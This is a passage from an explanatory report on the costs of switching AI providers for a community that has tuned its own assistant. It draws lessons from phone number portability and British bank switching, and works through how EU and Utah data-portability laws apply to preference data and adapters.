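The forum's figures are invented, but they show which parts of a move cost the most. Each comparison costs $2, which covers about two minutes of a member's time, plus recruiting members and checking their work. The forum needs 4,000 new comparisons of the new model's answers if it has its old data, but must make all 12,000 again if it has lost that data.

| Cost | With its data | Without its data |
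|---|---|---|
| Comparisons at $2 each | $8,000 | $24,000 |
| Training | $500 | $500 |
| Tests | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Members' review of the results | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Total | $17,500 | $33,500 |

Training is the smallest item in both columns. Almost all the money goes to people's judgment, so cheaper computing would barely change the total. A forum that had never tuned its model would avoid the first two costs but would still pay $9,000 for tests and review.

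If the new provider saves the forum $1,000 a month, the move pays for itself in 17.5 months with the data and 33.5 months without it. With interest at 1% a month, those periods become about 19 and 41 months. If the new model lasts 21 months, as GPT-4.1 did, the forum recovers its costs in time only if it has its data.

The data also limits what the old provider can charge. Over 24 months at the same interest rate, the provider could charge a forum that has its data about $820 a month more than a rival would before switching saved the forum money. Without the data, it could charge about $1,580 a month more. A saved copy of the comparisons therefore has some value even if the forum never moves, provided the forum can negotiate its price.

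The estimate of 4,000 new comparisons may be too high. If a reward model can label the new answers and two members check each of 400 pairs, as described earlier, the forum needs only 800 judgments, costing $1,600. The total cost then falls to $11,100, which the forum would recover in about 11 months. Volunteers could also do the comparisons for free, but all 4,000 would take them about 133 hours.

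### When the old model is retiring anyway

So far the calculation assumes that staying costs nothing. But if the provider is about to retire the base model, the forum has to rebuild its assistant even if it stays. Suppose that would cost $12,000, less than moving because the forum already knows the provider's tools and terms. Only the extra cost of moving then ties the forum to its provider:

extra cost of moving = cost of moving − cost of rebuilding with the same provider

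| | With its data | Without its data |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of moving | $17,500 | $33,500 |
| Cost of rebuilding with the same provider | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Extra cost of moving | $5,500 | $21,500 |
| Months to recover it at $1,000 a month | 5.5 | 21.5 |

Retirement makes it much easier for the forum to leave, although it forces the forum to spend at least $12,000. The amount the old provider could overcharge over 24 months falls from about $820 to $260 a month if the forum has its data, and from about $1,580 to $1,010 if it doesn't. The column for a forum without its data applies only if the old provider still holds the comparisons and will use them for retraining. In that case, most of the cost of switching comes from the provider's control of the data.

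The forum should therefore compare providers before it pays for a forced rebuild. If it spends $12,000 to stay and moves a month later, it still pays the full $17,500 to move. A rival has good reason to make its offer at that point, as Microsoft did when it invited OpenAI's customers to bring their training data.

Training costs only about $500, so the old provider could not keep the forum by offering free retraining alone. It would have to make testing and review cheaper or lower its price.

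Sometimes a community can't rebuild its tuning with the same provider. A community with a tuned GPT-4o at OpenAI, for example, can stay only by relying on prompts. Staying would avoid the cost of new comparisons and training, so the community would have to decide whether keeping its tuning is worth the extra cost of moving.

If the forum moves to another closed model, it will have to rebuild again when that model retires. A rebuild costing $12,000 every 21 months works out to about $570 a month. Running an open-weight model on the forum's own server would avoid these forced rebuilds, and the savings could go towards running the server.

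### Costs that only a group has

One manager can decide to change a company's provider, but the forum has to persuade its members, some of whom may see the move as a chance to reopen old disputes. For example, the dose rule needs new wording for the new model, and the one-third of members who voted against it may ask for another vote.

Members' choices also depend on one another if the assistant is more useful because everyone shares its rules and corrections. A group can then stay with a provider that most of its members would prefer to leave. *Coordination and Lock-In* treats this dependence, called a network effect, as a source of lock-in separate from each customer's switching cost. The forum can avoid the problem by voting and moving everyone together. A looser community may split instead, and if both halves want a tuned assistant, each must pay for its own training, tests and review.

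Volunteers have to learn the new system too. Suppose the organizers spend 60 hours on meetings and the vote, and 30 moderators each need four hours of training. That makes 180 hours, or $4,500 of volunteer time at $25 an hour. The money saved by switching goes to the forum's budget, so the volunteers who do the extra work may see little benefit.

Some members may leave because they don't want another company to receive their health questions. If members give the forum $6,000 a month and those who leave had given 5% of it, the forum loses $300 a month and its net saving falls from $1,000 to $700. Others may leave because they miss the old assistant's manner. Narayanan and Kapur point to the public campaign that led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o in 2025 as a sign of how attached people can become to a model's personality. But if the old model is retiring anyway, the forum would probably lose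 those members even if it stayed with the same provider.

With these costs included, a forum forced to rebuild would recover the extra cost of moving in about 14 months if it has its data ($10,000 / $700), and in about 37 months if it doesn't ($26,000 / $700).

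## What number portability and bank switching achieved

In theory, a right to switch providers can help customers or just cost them their early discounts. Phone companies and banks have operated under such rights long enough to show what happens in practice. Singapore began letting mobile customers keep their numbers when they changed company in 1997, and many countries followed. Britain has had an official service for switching bank accounts since 2013.

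### How a phone number moves

Phone networks used to identify which company served a customer from the customer's phone number. Viard describes how this worked for American toll-free numbers, which businesses advertise so that customers can call them for free. In a number such as 800-234-5678, the digits 234 were assigned to one long-distance company, and local phone companies sent it every call to a number beginning with 800-234. A business had to give up its number to switch long-distance companies.

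On 1 May 1993 the local telephone companies introduced a system that looks up each toll-free number in a database. When a business switches carriers, its database entry changes and its number stays the same. The technology had been available since 1987, but a court ruling that it belonged to AT&T, the largest long-distance company, delayed portability by six years.

Mobile networks also use a shared database, but the steps for customers vary. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Mobile Number Portability in Hong Kong* describes a simple version in which the customer fills in a form at the new company and the new company contacts the old one. In the Philippines, the customer must get a nine-digit code from the old company and take it to the new one within 15 days.

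### What happened to prices

Viard studied 219 AT&T contracts with large businesses, filed between 1990 and 1994. Some included toll-free calls, while others covered only ordinary calls, for which customers could always switch companies and keep their numbers. After allowing for AT&T's costs, Viard found that portability lowered prices only on the contracts with toll-free calls. The average contract became 4.4% cheaper. Toll-free calls made up 31% of the average contract, so their price fell by about 14% (4.4 / 0.31). Prices for toll-free services that AT&T and MCI sold separately fell by a similar amount.

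Some of the fall in prices came after the regulator decided on portability in August 1991 but before anyone could move a number. The market was also growing quickly, with toll-free minutes rising almost ninefold between 1985 and 1999. In theory, prices could have risen in such a market, but they fell, which is encouraging for customers in AI, another fast-growing market.

Studies of mobile number portability also found lower prices. *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (Park, 2011) and *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* (Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu, 2025) examined the United States, where mobile portability began in November 2003. *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare* (Cho, Ferreira and Telang, 2013) used data from 47 companies in 15 EU countries. *Measuring the effects of mobile number portability on service prices*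 (Lyons, 2010) compared 30 countries.

| Study | Market | Estimated effect on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Viard | US toll-free calls, 1993 | Down about 14% |
| Park | US mobile plans, 2003 | Down 1.0% on small plans, 4.8% on medium ones and 6.8% on large ones |
| Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu | US mobile plans, 2003 | Down 5.4% |
| Cho and colleagues | 15 EU countries, 1999 to 2006 | Down at least 4.15% |
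| Lyons | 30 countries, 1999 to 2006 | Down 8–9% at first and 12–15% in the long run where moving took five days or less; no clear effect where it took longer |

The American mobile results are less certain than Viard's. All major US markets got portability at the same time, and mobile prices were already falling, so some of the drop might have happened anyway. The international studies could compare countries that introduced portability at different times. But Lyons's result depends heavily on statistical adjustment, since unadjusted prices were slightly higher where customers could keep their numbers.

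Heavy users gained the most. Park found an average saving of $0.19 a month on the smallest mobile plans and $10.29 on the largest. Viard also found bigger price cuts on bigger contracts, which would make sense if switching had been hardest for large customers.

### Which companies gained customers

Portability doesn't necessarily help small companies. In Hong Kong, calls between customers of the same network were cheaper, so a large network was more attractive to join. *Price Competition with Reduced Consumer Switching Costs* (Shi, Chiang and Rhee, 2006) found that portability lowered prices there but may have helped the larger networks gain market share.

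In the United States, customers moved towards better service. Verizon, which had the best quality scores in the data that Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu used, cut its prices by 5.6% and gained 1.3 percentage points of market share. AT&T, which had the worst scores, cut its prices by 5.7% and lost 4.2 points. Many of its customers had apparently put up with poor service to keep their numbers.

Number portability may help a new provider only briefly. Olivo, Flores and Bañez (2025) found in *Competition Impact Assessment of the Mobile Number Portability Act (RA No. 11202)* that DITO, the newest of three Philippine networks, attracted many customers from its rivals in the first ten months of portability, but its gains then shrank.

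### Where portability changed little

Slow transfers discourage people from using portability. Lyons cites a British study in which moving a number initially took 25 days on average, and only 12% of residential customers who changed company kept their numbers. When the average fell to five days, that share rose to about 18%, and the share among businesses rose from half to about 80%.

High fees also discourage people. A comparison of six countries, cited by Lyons, suggests that a fee below about a fifth of the monthly bill isn't a major deterrent. Removing a low fee didn't seem to attract more users.

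The Philippine number portability service is free and takes no more than 48 hours, yet people moved only 0.05% of registered numbers in its first three years. The comparable figure for the United States and India is about 5%. In a survey of 452 mobile users, 80% knew nothing about the number portability law, and 31% of that group said they would probably have switched if they had known. But most of the people who didn't plan to switch said they were satisfied with their network, so publicity alone may not raise the number much.

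Portability's effect can also depend on the type of customer. According to the head of the Thai phone industry's clearing house, portability had little effect on the country's phone companies because most customers used prepaid plans (Cuya 2010, *Thailand*). Someone without a contract or a widely known number can switch by buying a new SIM card.

A study cited by Lyons found that number portability in South Korea cut switching costs by more than 35%, but service fees kept falling at about the same rate as before. In March 2025, the country's competition regulator fined three phone companies a total of 114 billion won, or about $78 million. According to MLex's *South Korean telecom giants fined by KFTC for customer-switching collusion* (2025), the regulator found that from 2015 to 2022 they had coordinated sales incentives so that none gained too many customers through portability. Asia Business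 Daily's *114 Billion Won Fine* reported that the companies denied colluding and said they had followed another regulator's rules.

### Switching a bank account in Britain

The Current Account Switch Service moves a customer's regular payments to a new bank and closes the old account. The customer deals with the new bank, which arranges the move. The service also redirects money later sent to the old account, such as a salary from an employer the customer forgot to tell about the change.

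The Current Account Switch Service works reliably. According to its dashboard for April to June 2026, it has completed 99.3% of switches within seven working days. By the end of June it had handled 12.9 million switches and redirected 191 million payments since its launch, though a fault at one bank inflated the payments figure.

Customers completed 411,384 switches between July and September, according to *Current Account Switch Service records highest quarter of switching since 2023* (2026), and about 1.37 million in the four quarters to September. Retail Banker International reports that 51 million British adults have a current account, so roughly 2.7% switched in a year. That percentage excludes people who moved their money without using the service.

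Lack of awareness can't be the main reason for the low rate, because 75% of people know about the service. The benefit of moving probably matters more. Customers made a record 1,457,165 switches in 2023. The Independent notes that high interest rates were raising returns on savings at the time, which gave people a reason to compare banks.

Both established and new banks have gained customers through switching. Between January and March 2026, Nationwide, a long-established building society, had a net gain of 58,448 customers, compared with 24,349 for Lloyds and 21,894 for Monzo, an app-based bank founded in 2015, according to the service's July announcement. These counts don't show whether the risk of losing customers has led banks to offer better accounts.

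The wider effect on competition is disputed. A&O Shearman's *UK CMA final decision of the SME Banking Undertakings 2002* (2025) reports that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, cited increased competition since 2002 in its December 2025 decision on an old rule for small-business banking. Innovate Finance, a trade body for financial technology companies, doubts that the market for small-business loans and deposits has become materially less concentrated. Neither view shows how much the switching service affected competition.

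### Open Banking

Open Banking lets customers share their account data without leaving their bank. With a customer's permission, another company can read transactions or start a payment through a standard interface. For example, a budgeting app can show up-to-date spending from three banks together, whereas a downloaded statement would be out of date after the next purchase.

By July 2026 people in the UK had made more than a billion Open Banking payments, according to PYMNTS's *Open Banking Reaches 1 Billion Payment Milestone in the UK* (2026). This shows that continuing access can work on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about competition, because a customer can make hundreds of these payments without ever considering another bank.

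### Which conditions seem to matter

The table lists conditions that may explain why some of these schemes worked, with an equivalent of each for the patients' forum. Only the evidence on speed and fees compares schemes that differed in those respects. The other conditions are mostly features of schemes that people use, so it is plausible, but not established, that they mattered.

| Condition | Strength of the evidence | Equivalent for the forum |
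|---|---|---|
| Fast transfer | Good: prices fell only where moving a number was quick | Files arrive well before the old model retires |
| Low fees | Fairly good: high fees deter people, but free transfer adds little to a low fee | Cheap export of training files and test history |
| Common format | Plausible: phone networks and banks all use one | One layout for comparisons, reasons and coded voters |
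| Receiver able to use what arrives | Plausible: any network can serve a moved number | New provider accepts preference pairs for training |
| New supplier carries out the move | Plausible: Hong Kong and Britain do this | New provider collects the files with the forum's permission |
| Continuing access | Plausible: redirection and Open Banking both provide it | Old model keeps running while members test the new one |
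| An enforcer | Some evidence from individual cases | A regulator can act if the old provider delays |

The case for letting the new supplier handle the move rests mainly on incentives. Olivo and colleagues note that a phone company earns nothing from helping a customer leave, while the company receiving the customer wants the transfer to go smoothly. In the Philippines, customers still need the code from their old company. But few people there know about portability, so the low number of transfers is only weak evidence that this step deters them.

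The need for an enforcer is also debated. In 2017 the switching service's operator gave the CMA formal undertakings on matters such as governance, redirection and public awareness. Lloyds Banking Group argues the service now works well without them. *Pay.UK response to CMA CASS undertakings* (2026), from the current operator, says removing them could simplify regulation. In August 2026 the CMA's *Provisional decision* proposed keeping them.

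Relying on companies' goodwill calls for some caution. Banks must send a payment history to customers who close an account, but Lloyds broke this rule, according to the law firm CMS's *CMA: Retail Banking Market Investigation Order* (2026). The CMA wrote to the bank and took no further action after seeing what Lloyds had done about the breach. The Korean case suggests that a regulator also has to watch how companies compete once the transfer system is running.

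### Why a tuned assistant is harder to move

A phone number is only a label, so it works as it did before once the database points to the new network. A payment instruction is almost as simple, since it specifies an account, an amount and a date, and any bank can carry it out.

The forum's preference pairs have a different effect on each model trained on them, as Sun and colleagues' experiment showed. Even if a law gave the forum all its files immediately, free and in a perfect format, the new assistant might answer members differently from the old one.

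Portability would therefore remove a smaller share of the cost for the forum than for a business changing phone companies. A business that keeps its toll-free number avoids reprinting every advertisement, but the forum would still face about half of its estimated moving costs even if it took all its data.

It is also harder to check whether a move between AI providers has worked. Anyone can call a phone number to see whether it works, and a regulator can count how many bank switches finish within seven working days. A regulator could check whether an AI provider handed over a file on time, but it couldn't easily tell whether the new assistant treats a frightened patient as the old one did. It would be unreasonable to hold the old provider responsible for how the new assistant behaves.

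Redirection has no exact equivalent either. The forum can easily send members' questions to the new model, but doing so doesn't transfer the old model's behaviour. The nearest substitute would be to keep the old tuned model running for a while after the forum chooses a new provider. Members could then compare the two assistants, and the forum could collect the old model's answers for distillation if the old provider's terms allowed it.

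Portability might also lower prices less for AI than it did for toll-free calls. American rules required AT&T to charge new and existing customers the same toll-free prices, so a price cut reached customers who had no plans to leave. An AI provider that negotiates separately with each community could give discounts only to those that threaten to move. If few communities used the right to move, the fixed cost per move could also be high. Philippine phone companies pay for a system that can move 10 million numbers a year, but only about 22,000 people a year use it.

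The comparison with phone numbers works best for a tuned open-weight model. If the forum has the adapter and the exact base model, it can run them on another company's machines and get nearly the same answers. A rule requiring hosts to release those files would closely resemble number portability.

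## What data-portability law gives a community

Number portability laws set out exactly what had to move, but no law does this for a community's AI tuning. Legislators wrote the main data-portability laws with personal files, social networks and cloud computing in mind, so a community has to work out which of its assets each law covers. Suppose the patients' forum is a registered association in the EU and its tuned model runs on an American provider's servers.

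### The GDPR's right for individuals

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 20 gives each person a right to receive the personal data "which he or she has provided to a controller" in a machine-readable format. The controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data. The right applies only if the controller relies on the person's consent or on a contract, and processes the data by automated means (Wong and Henderson, 2019, *How portable is portable?*). People can also have one controller send their data directly to another, but only "where technically feasible".

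The word "provided" limits the right. Europe's data-protection authorities interpret it to include what a person typed and what a service observed, such as clicks, but not what the service inferred. A forum member with her own chatbot account can therefore ask for the questions she typed. She can't use Article 20 to move the company's inference that she worries about side effects, although a separate right of access may let her see it. It is less clear whether the right covers the chatbot's answers, since she prompted them but didn't write them.

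The forum has no right under Article 20, which protects only individuals. It is also probably the controller for its own assistant, with the provider processing data on the forum's instructions. A member who wants a copy of her comparisons would then have to ask the forum. Under Article 28, the forum's contract with the provider must state that, when the service ends, the provider will delete or return all personal data, whichever the forum chooses. This covers members' questions and coded choices, but not the rulebook, which contains no personal data.

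If the comparisons were in members' personal accounts instead, the forum would have to ask each member to request a copy and share it. Suppose 500 members had made 24 comparisons each. If 300 took part, the forum would recover 7,200 of its 12,000 comparisons. Members who opposed the move would be the least likely to help, so the missing comparisons wouldn't be a random sample, and the new assistant would learn less about those members' preferences. EU law recognises data cooperatives, which help members negotiate over the use of their data, but the right to portability still belongs to each member.

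Wong and Henderson examined companies' responses to 230 real data-portability requests and found that file formats varied and that requests were sometimes hard to make or interpret. In *Data Portability between Online Services* (2021), Syrmoudis, Mager and colleagues studied exports and imports at 182 services and concluded that the promise of easy transfers was "far from being fulfilled".

In a later study, Syrmoudis, Mager and Grossklags (2024) followed 129 services for three years. Only 16% of them could provide a compliant export every year. Financial services and social networks did best, while entertainment and travel companies did worst. The amount of data people could export and the number of services that would import it did not improve between 2020 and 2022. These figures are weak evidence about AI companies because they date from before most people had used an AI chatbot. Several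 AI companies now offer exports and imports voluntarily.

Few people seem to use the right to data portability. Kuebler-Wachendorff, Luzsa and colleagues (2021) found in *The Right to Data Portability* that consumers barely knew about it, whereas Britain's bank switching service was better known.

### Continuous access under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to gatekeepers, the very large platform companies that the European Commission has designated. Article 6(9) lets their users move the data they provide or generate, free of charge and with "continuous and real-time access". This is more useful than a one-off file because another service can keep receiving new data. Users can also authorise someone else to collect the data, so members of a Facebook group could let the forum receive their posts as they write them.

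Moderation decisions are less straightforward, because a moderator writes them about another member's post. The DMA also gives business users access to data about their own and their customers' activity on a platform. However, it defines business users as those acting in a commercial or professional capacity, which may exclude a forum run by volunteers.

The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) found that more than 40 companies, most of them small or medium-sized, had built the new portability tools into their services. People can now transfer their Facebook posts, Amazon purchases and Google searches, for example. That is a modest number of companies for platforms of this size, and the Commission was reviewing a law it enforces itself. The Commission also acknowledged that users and small businesses often don't know what the law offers them.

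Developers have had trouble getting access too. *Interoperability and the DMA in Action* (2024), a report on their experiences, identified the gatekeepers' verification of outside developers as an obstacle. Volunteers at a patients' forum might find these checks harder to pass than a company would.

The DMA doesn't currently help the forum move its tuned model. As of April 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the seven gatekeepers (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft), and none of the gatekeepers' 23 designated services was an AI chatbot. This could change, because the law allows the Commission to designate virtual assistants, and the Commission is assessing whether some AI services qualify. But designation would mainly help individual users move their conversations, and it wouldn't give the forum a right to its adapter.

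Cloud services could matter more to communities. In November 2025 the Commission opened two investigations into whether Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services should be designated gatekeepers for cloud computing. Communities can tune OpenAI's models on Azure and Claude on Amazon's Bedrock, so designation could affect both kinds of tuning. In a third investigation, the Commission is assessing whether the DMA's current obligations work for cloud services. It expects to publish its final report by May 2027, according to *Regulating Data* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

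### Switching rights under the Data Act

The EU's Data Act is more promising for the forum because its switching rights belong to the customer, which can be an organisation. These rights have applied since 12 September 2025 and cover "data processing services" for customers in the EU, wherever the provider is based. The official text on EUR-Lex describes these services as giving customers on-demand access to "a shared pool of configurable, scalable and elastic computing resources". Legislators were thinking mainly of cloud computing.

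Whether this includes a hosted AI model is open to interpretation. A post on Oxford Law Blogs argues that it does when a business pays per token and can increase its use at will, because the customer is in effect buying computing power. The case is stronger for Azure and Bedrock, which are part of larger cloud services. The post says consumer chatbots probably fall outside the law, since their users pay for answers.

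But the definition is still disputed. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* points out that the result may depend on whether a court looks at the infrastructure behind a service or at what the customer receives. The forum's tuned model runs on a large pool of computers, but the forum receives only answers. The argument on Oxford Law Blogs seems stronger for a fine-tuning service, where the customer orders training runs as well as answers.

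If the law applies, the forum can take its exportable data, which means the "input and output data, including metadata" generated directly or indirectly by its use of the service. This should include the uploaded training file, saved prompts, past test results and any questions and answers the provider still stores. The definition excludes material protected by the intellectual property rights or trade secrets of the provider or a third party. Until EU-wide technical standards exist for this type of service, the provider must supply the data on request in a commonly used, machine-readable format.

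A right to export old answers doesn't clearly include a right to train a new model on them. Providers must remove contractual obstacles to moving, and the forum could argue that a ban on training competing models is one. The provider could reply that the ban restricts how a file is used after export. The text doesn't address such bans directly.

The law sets a timetable:

1. The customer gives notice, which the contract can't set at more than two months.
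2. The provider then has up to 30 days to complete the transfer. If it can justify why this is technically impossible, it may take up to seven months. The customer can also extend the period once, for as long as it thinks appropriate.
3. The customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.
4. After a successful move, the provider must erase the customer's exportable data and digital assets.

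The contract stays in force during the transfer, and the provider has to keep the service running. The forum could use this time to compare the two assistants, but probably not to delay the retirement of its base model, because the provider has to continue only what the contract promised, and contracts usually let the provider retire models.

The notice period can also be too long to help. Suppose a community with a tuned GPT-4o gave OpenAI notice on 7 December 2026 under a contract that required two months' notice. The transfer period would begin on 7 February, more than three weeks after the model's shutdown. The law firm Taylor Wessing says some providers' contracts simplify the formal process, but a community that can download its files today is better off doing that than waiting.

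The final erasure protects patients' privacy and, as Taylor Wessing notes, makes it harder for providers to keep using the data for analytics and product improvement. Because of the erasure, the forum should open and check every file before the retrieval period ends.

### What the old provider doesn't have to do

The Data Act's concept of functional equivalence is very close to what the forum wants. It means that, for features both services share, the new service delivers a "materially comparable outcome in response to the same input". For the forum, that would mean an assistant that gives similar advice when a member asks the same question.

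Under the EU Data Act, only providers of basic infrastructure, such as servers and networks, must help customers get comparable results from a new provider's service. A company that hosts and tunes models also supplies software, so it only has to offer open interfaces and export the data. Even infrastructure providers don't have to rebuild the service elsewhere. Orrick's *The Updated EU Data Act FAQs* (2025) reports that the Commission's guidance confirms this limit. A notice in the European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026) states that the guidance isn't binding.

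This seems a reasonable limit for AI, since the old provider can't see inside the new provider's model.

### The end of switching charges

From 12 January 2027, providers can't charge customers for the switching work that the law requires, including the transfer of data out of their systems. Until then they can charge no more than their direct costs. They can still charge ordinary service fees and penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. Nordqvist (2026) adds in *EU cloud switching fees end in January* that customers may still pay their own migration costs, and data charges when they use two providers in parallel.

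The change will save the forum almost nothing. If each preference pair takes up about 3 kilobytes, all 12,000 come to about 36 megabytes. At $0.10 a gigabyte, downloading them would cost less than half a cent, out of an estimated $17,500 for the whole move. The ban matters far more to companies with huge archives of video or sensor data.

### Whose property is an adapter?

The Data Act doesn't mention adapters, but a customer could take one from a provider under either of two definitions. The adapter might be exportable data, because the customer's use of the training service generated it. Or it might be a "digital asset", meaning something in digital form that the customer has a right to use "independently from the contractual relationship" with the old provider.

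The forum has a good argument that the adapter is exportable data. It supplied the comparisons and paid for the training job that produced the adapter. The definition includes data that the customer's use "cogenerated", so the forum needn't have made the adapter alone. The exclusion for trade secrets protects the provider's secrets, but the adapter mostly reflects members' preferences. A provider must also list in the contract any internal data it withholds to protect trade secrets, and these exceptions can't impede or delay a move. Copyright probably doesn't protect an adapter either, since a program calculated its numbers.

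The provider can answer that the forum's right to use the adapter comes entirely from its contract with the provider, so the adapter isn't the forum's digital asset. Taylor Wessing interprets digital assets as essentially content or intellectual property that the customer uploaded, and the forum uploaded comparisons rather than an adapter.

The provider can also argue that transferring an adapter would expose trade secrets, because the size and number of its matrices reveal the width and some of the structure of the closed base model. Article 30(6) exempts providers from transferring digital assets that are trade secrets or are protected by intellectual property rights. Hogan Lovells' *Cloud and Edge Computing Services* also lists such assets as non-exportable.

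For a closed model, the provider's case looks stronger, mainly because of the trade-secret exception. Even if the forum won, it would gain little, since it couldn't run the adapter without the base model.

The forum's case is much stronger if it tuned an open-weight model on a hosted service. The base model's structure is already public, and its licence gives the forum its own right to use it. The forum could also run the adapter elsewhere immediately. A host that refused to export the adapter, as Azure did in 2024, would find it hard to argue that the file exposes a secret about the base model, but it might still claim that its own training method is secret.

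### Proposed changes in the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, could weaken the Data Act's switching rights under contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025. It would exempt services that the provider has largely adapted to a customer's needs. It would also exempt small and medium-sized providers, and those slightly larger, unless they sell basic infrastructure. Simmons & Simmons notes that the ban on switching charges would still apply in both cases.

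A provider might call a tuned model an adapted service. The forum could reply that it adapted the model itself, with a tool offered to everyone. Two committees of the European Parliament want to delete both exemptions, partly because they expect providers to relabel standard products as custom-made. The exemption for smaller providers could affect more communities, since some hosts of open-weight models may be small enough to qualify. A community with an old contract could probably avoid that exemption by signing a new one.

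The Data Act relaxes several duties for services that a provider built mainly for one customer and doesn't sell widely, but that exception shouldn't cover self-serve tuning. None of the switching rules apply to time-limited test versions, so a community should check whether its provider labels fine-tuning as a preview.

The proposals aren't law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that national governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. The two sides then have to agree on a text. An earlier Council draft would have expressly allowed proportionate penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early. Greenberg Traurig adds that neither the Commission nor the Council has clarified whether customers can end such a contract early or can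 only demand their data. A forum that prepays for a year to get a discount is therefore taking some legal risk.

National authorities are starting to enforce the current rules. Germany's implementing law took effect on 30 May 2026 and made the Federal Network Agency responsible for complaints. A German forum whose provider refused to export its training file could complain to the agency instead of going to court.

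### Utah and other American states

Utah's Digital Choice Act took effect on 1 July 2026 and covers social media. Under Utah Code's *Data portability requirements* (2026), people who request their personal data must also receive their social graph, the record of whom they are connected to. Under its *Data interoperability requirements* (2026), companies must also build interfaces that let users share a common set of data between services. Digital Policy Alert's *Utah Digital Choice Act (HB 418) including enforcement provisions enters into force* reports that the state's Division of Consumer Protection can fine companies that don't comply.

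The social graph could help a group stay together. If the forum had started on a large social network, its Utah members could use their connections to find one another again on a new site. The GDPR's individual downloads do little to help with this. But the Utah law gives the forum no right to a tuned model, and a chatbot that shows people only their own conversations is unlikely to count as social media. This may change on 1 July 2027, when new definitions will replace the current ones, according to the official text of the *Utah Digital Choice Act* in the Utah Code.

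California and several other states have general privacy laws that let people obtain their data in a portable form. California's law may go further than the GDPR in one respect, because the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can request the inferences a business has made about them. Like the GDPR's, these rights belong to individuals, so a forum in California would still have to collect data member by member.

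### Standards for moving AI data

A legal right to a file is of limited use if the new service can't read it. The Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit that maintains open-source software for moving personal data between online services, has been working on this problem. Its *The future of generative AI is personal* gives the example of an artist who spends months teaching an AI system her taste. Even if she could download her customisations, another system might not be able to interpret them.

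The Data Transfer Initiative's *Digging in on personal AI portability* suggests that portable data should include what users enter, what the model answers and what the system observes about users, such as screen captures. It argues for including answers because users help create them. It excludes derived data, which a company produces internally and doesn't show to the user. Under this approach, the forum's preference pairs could move, since they consist of questions, answers and members' choices, but the adapter would probably stay with the original provider.

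The Initiative recognises that this distinction has a weakness, because a company could process everything it observes with its own methods and discard the original data, leaving nothing that it had to hand over. If a provider turned members' comparisons into an adapter and then deleted the comparisons, it would have nothing that it had to give the forum. The forum could prevent this by keeping a copy on its own server or by having a contract that requires the provider to keep the original file until the forum leaves.

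The Initiative also doubts that portability can transfer the whole experience of an AI service, because so much depends on the model. It proposes a shared data model, meaning a common way to organise the files, and has sought funding for a neutral registry of trusted recipients. A registry could spare developers separate verification by each gatekeeper. For communities, a common format would also need fields for group decisions, such as who voted on a rule and which version they approved, because a format designed for one person's chats would leave these out.

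### Which law covers which asset

The table assumes that the forum is in the EU, that some members live in Utah, and that a hosted model counts as a data processing service. "Settled" means the law gives a fairly clear answer under those assumptions, and "open" means lawyers could reasonably disagree.

| Asset | GDPR, Article 20 | Digital Markets Act | Data Act | Utah's act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
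| Preference pairs stored at the provider | Settled for members' own questions and choices; open for the model's answers | Settled: no | Settled: forum can export them; open whether it can train on the answers | Settled: no |
| Adapter for a closed model | Settled: no | Settled: no | Open; provider has the stronger case | Settled: no |
| Adapter for a hosted open-weight model | Settled: no | Settled: no | Open; forum has the stronger case | Settled: no |
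| Rulebook saved in the provider's tools | Settled: no | Settled: no | Settled: yes | Settled: no |
| Test questions and past results | Settled: no | Settled: no | Settled: yes, but not the provider's own grading software | Settled: no |
| Members' posts on a gatekeeper's social network | Settled: each member's own | Settled: each member's own, continuously | Open; probably no | Settled: each Utah member's own |
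| Moderation decisions on that network | Open | Open | Open; probably no | Open |

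## Lock-in and control over AI values

Even if the law gets the forum all its files, the provider still decides how the base model behaves. Switching costs may therefore give providers some control over a community's values as well as its budget. The argument has four steps:

1. A provider sets its model's defaults, such as which questions it refuses and how blunt it is.
2. A community adapts those defaults with tuning and written rules.
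3. When the provider changes the defaults or retires the model, the community's adaptations may stop working as intended.
4. A community that can leave cheaply can refuse the change. One that can't leave must accept it or persuade the provider to reverse it.

How much control this gives the provider depends largely on how well persuasion works.

### Exit and voice

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organization ("exit") and complaining to it ("voice"). A complaint carries more information. If the forum cancels its account, the provider knows it has lost a customer but not that its new model lectures frightened patients.

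The ability to leave can make complaints more effective. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats leaving as a choice that causes losses and that an organization can prevent by changing its policy. Members who voice their complaints then gain a share of what is saved when nobody leaves.

Suppose a new default makes the assistant worth $8,000 less to the forum, and the provider would earn $10,000 if the forum stayed. With its data, the forum would pay $5,500 more to move than to stay, as estimated earlier. Leaving would therefore make it $2,500 better off than accepting the new default, so the provider has to offer a discount of at least that much to keep it. That leaves $7,500 to bargain over, and a forum with a voice can get part of it. Without its data, the forum would pay $21,500 more to move, so it would stay even without a discount.

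Making it easier to leave can also weaken a community's ability to push for change. The members who care most about blunt answers may be the first to move to another assistant, which leaves fewer people to complain. People who can't leave have more reason to organize, and a company may learn from their protests about harm it hadn't noticed. A community may be worst off when its most active members can leave but it can't credibly threaten to leave as a whole. A right to export preferences and tuning could put a community in that position if the export is slow or partial.

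### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers.

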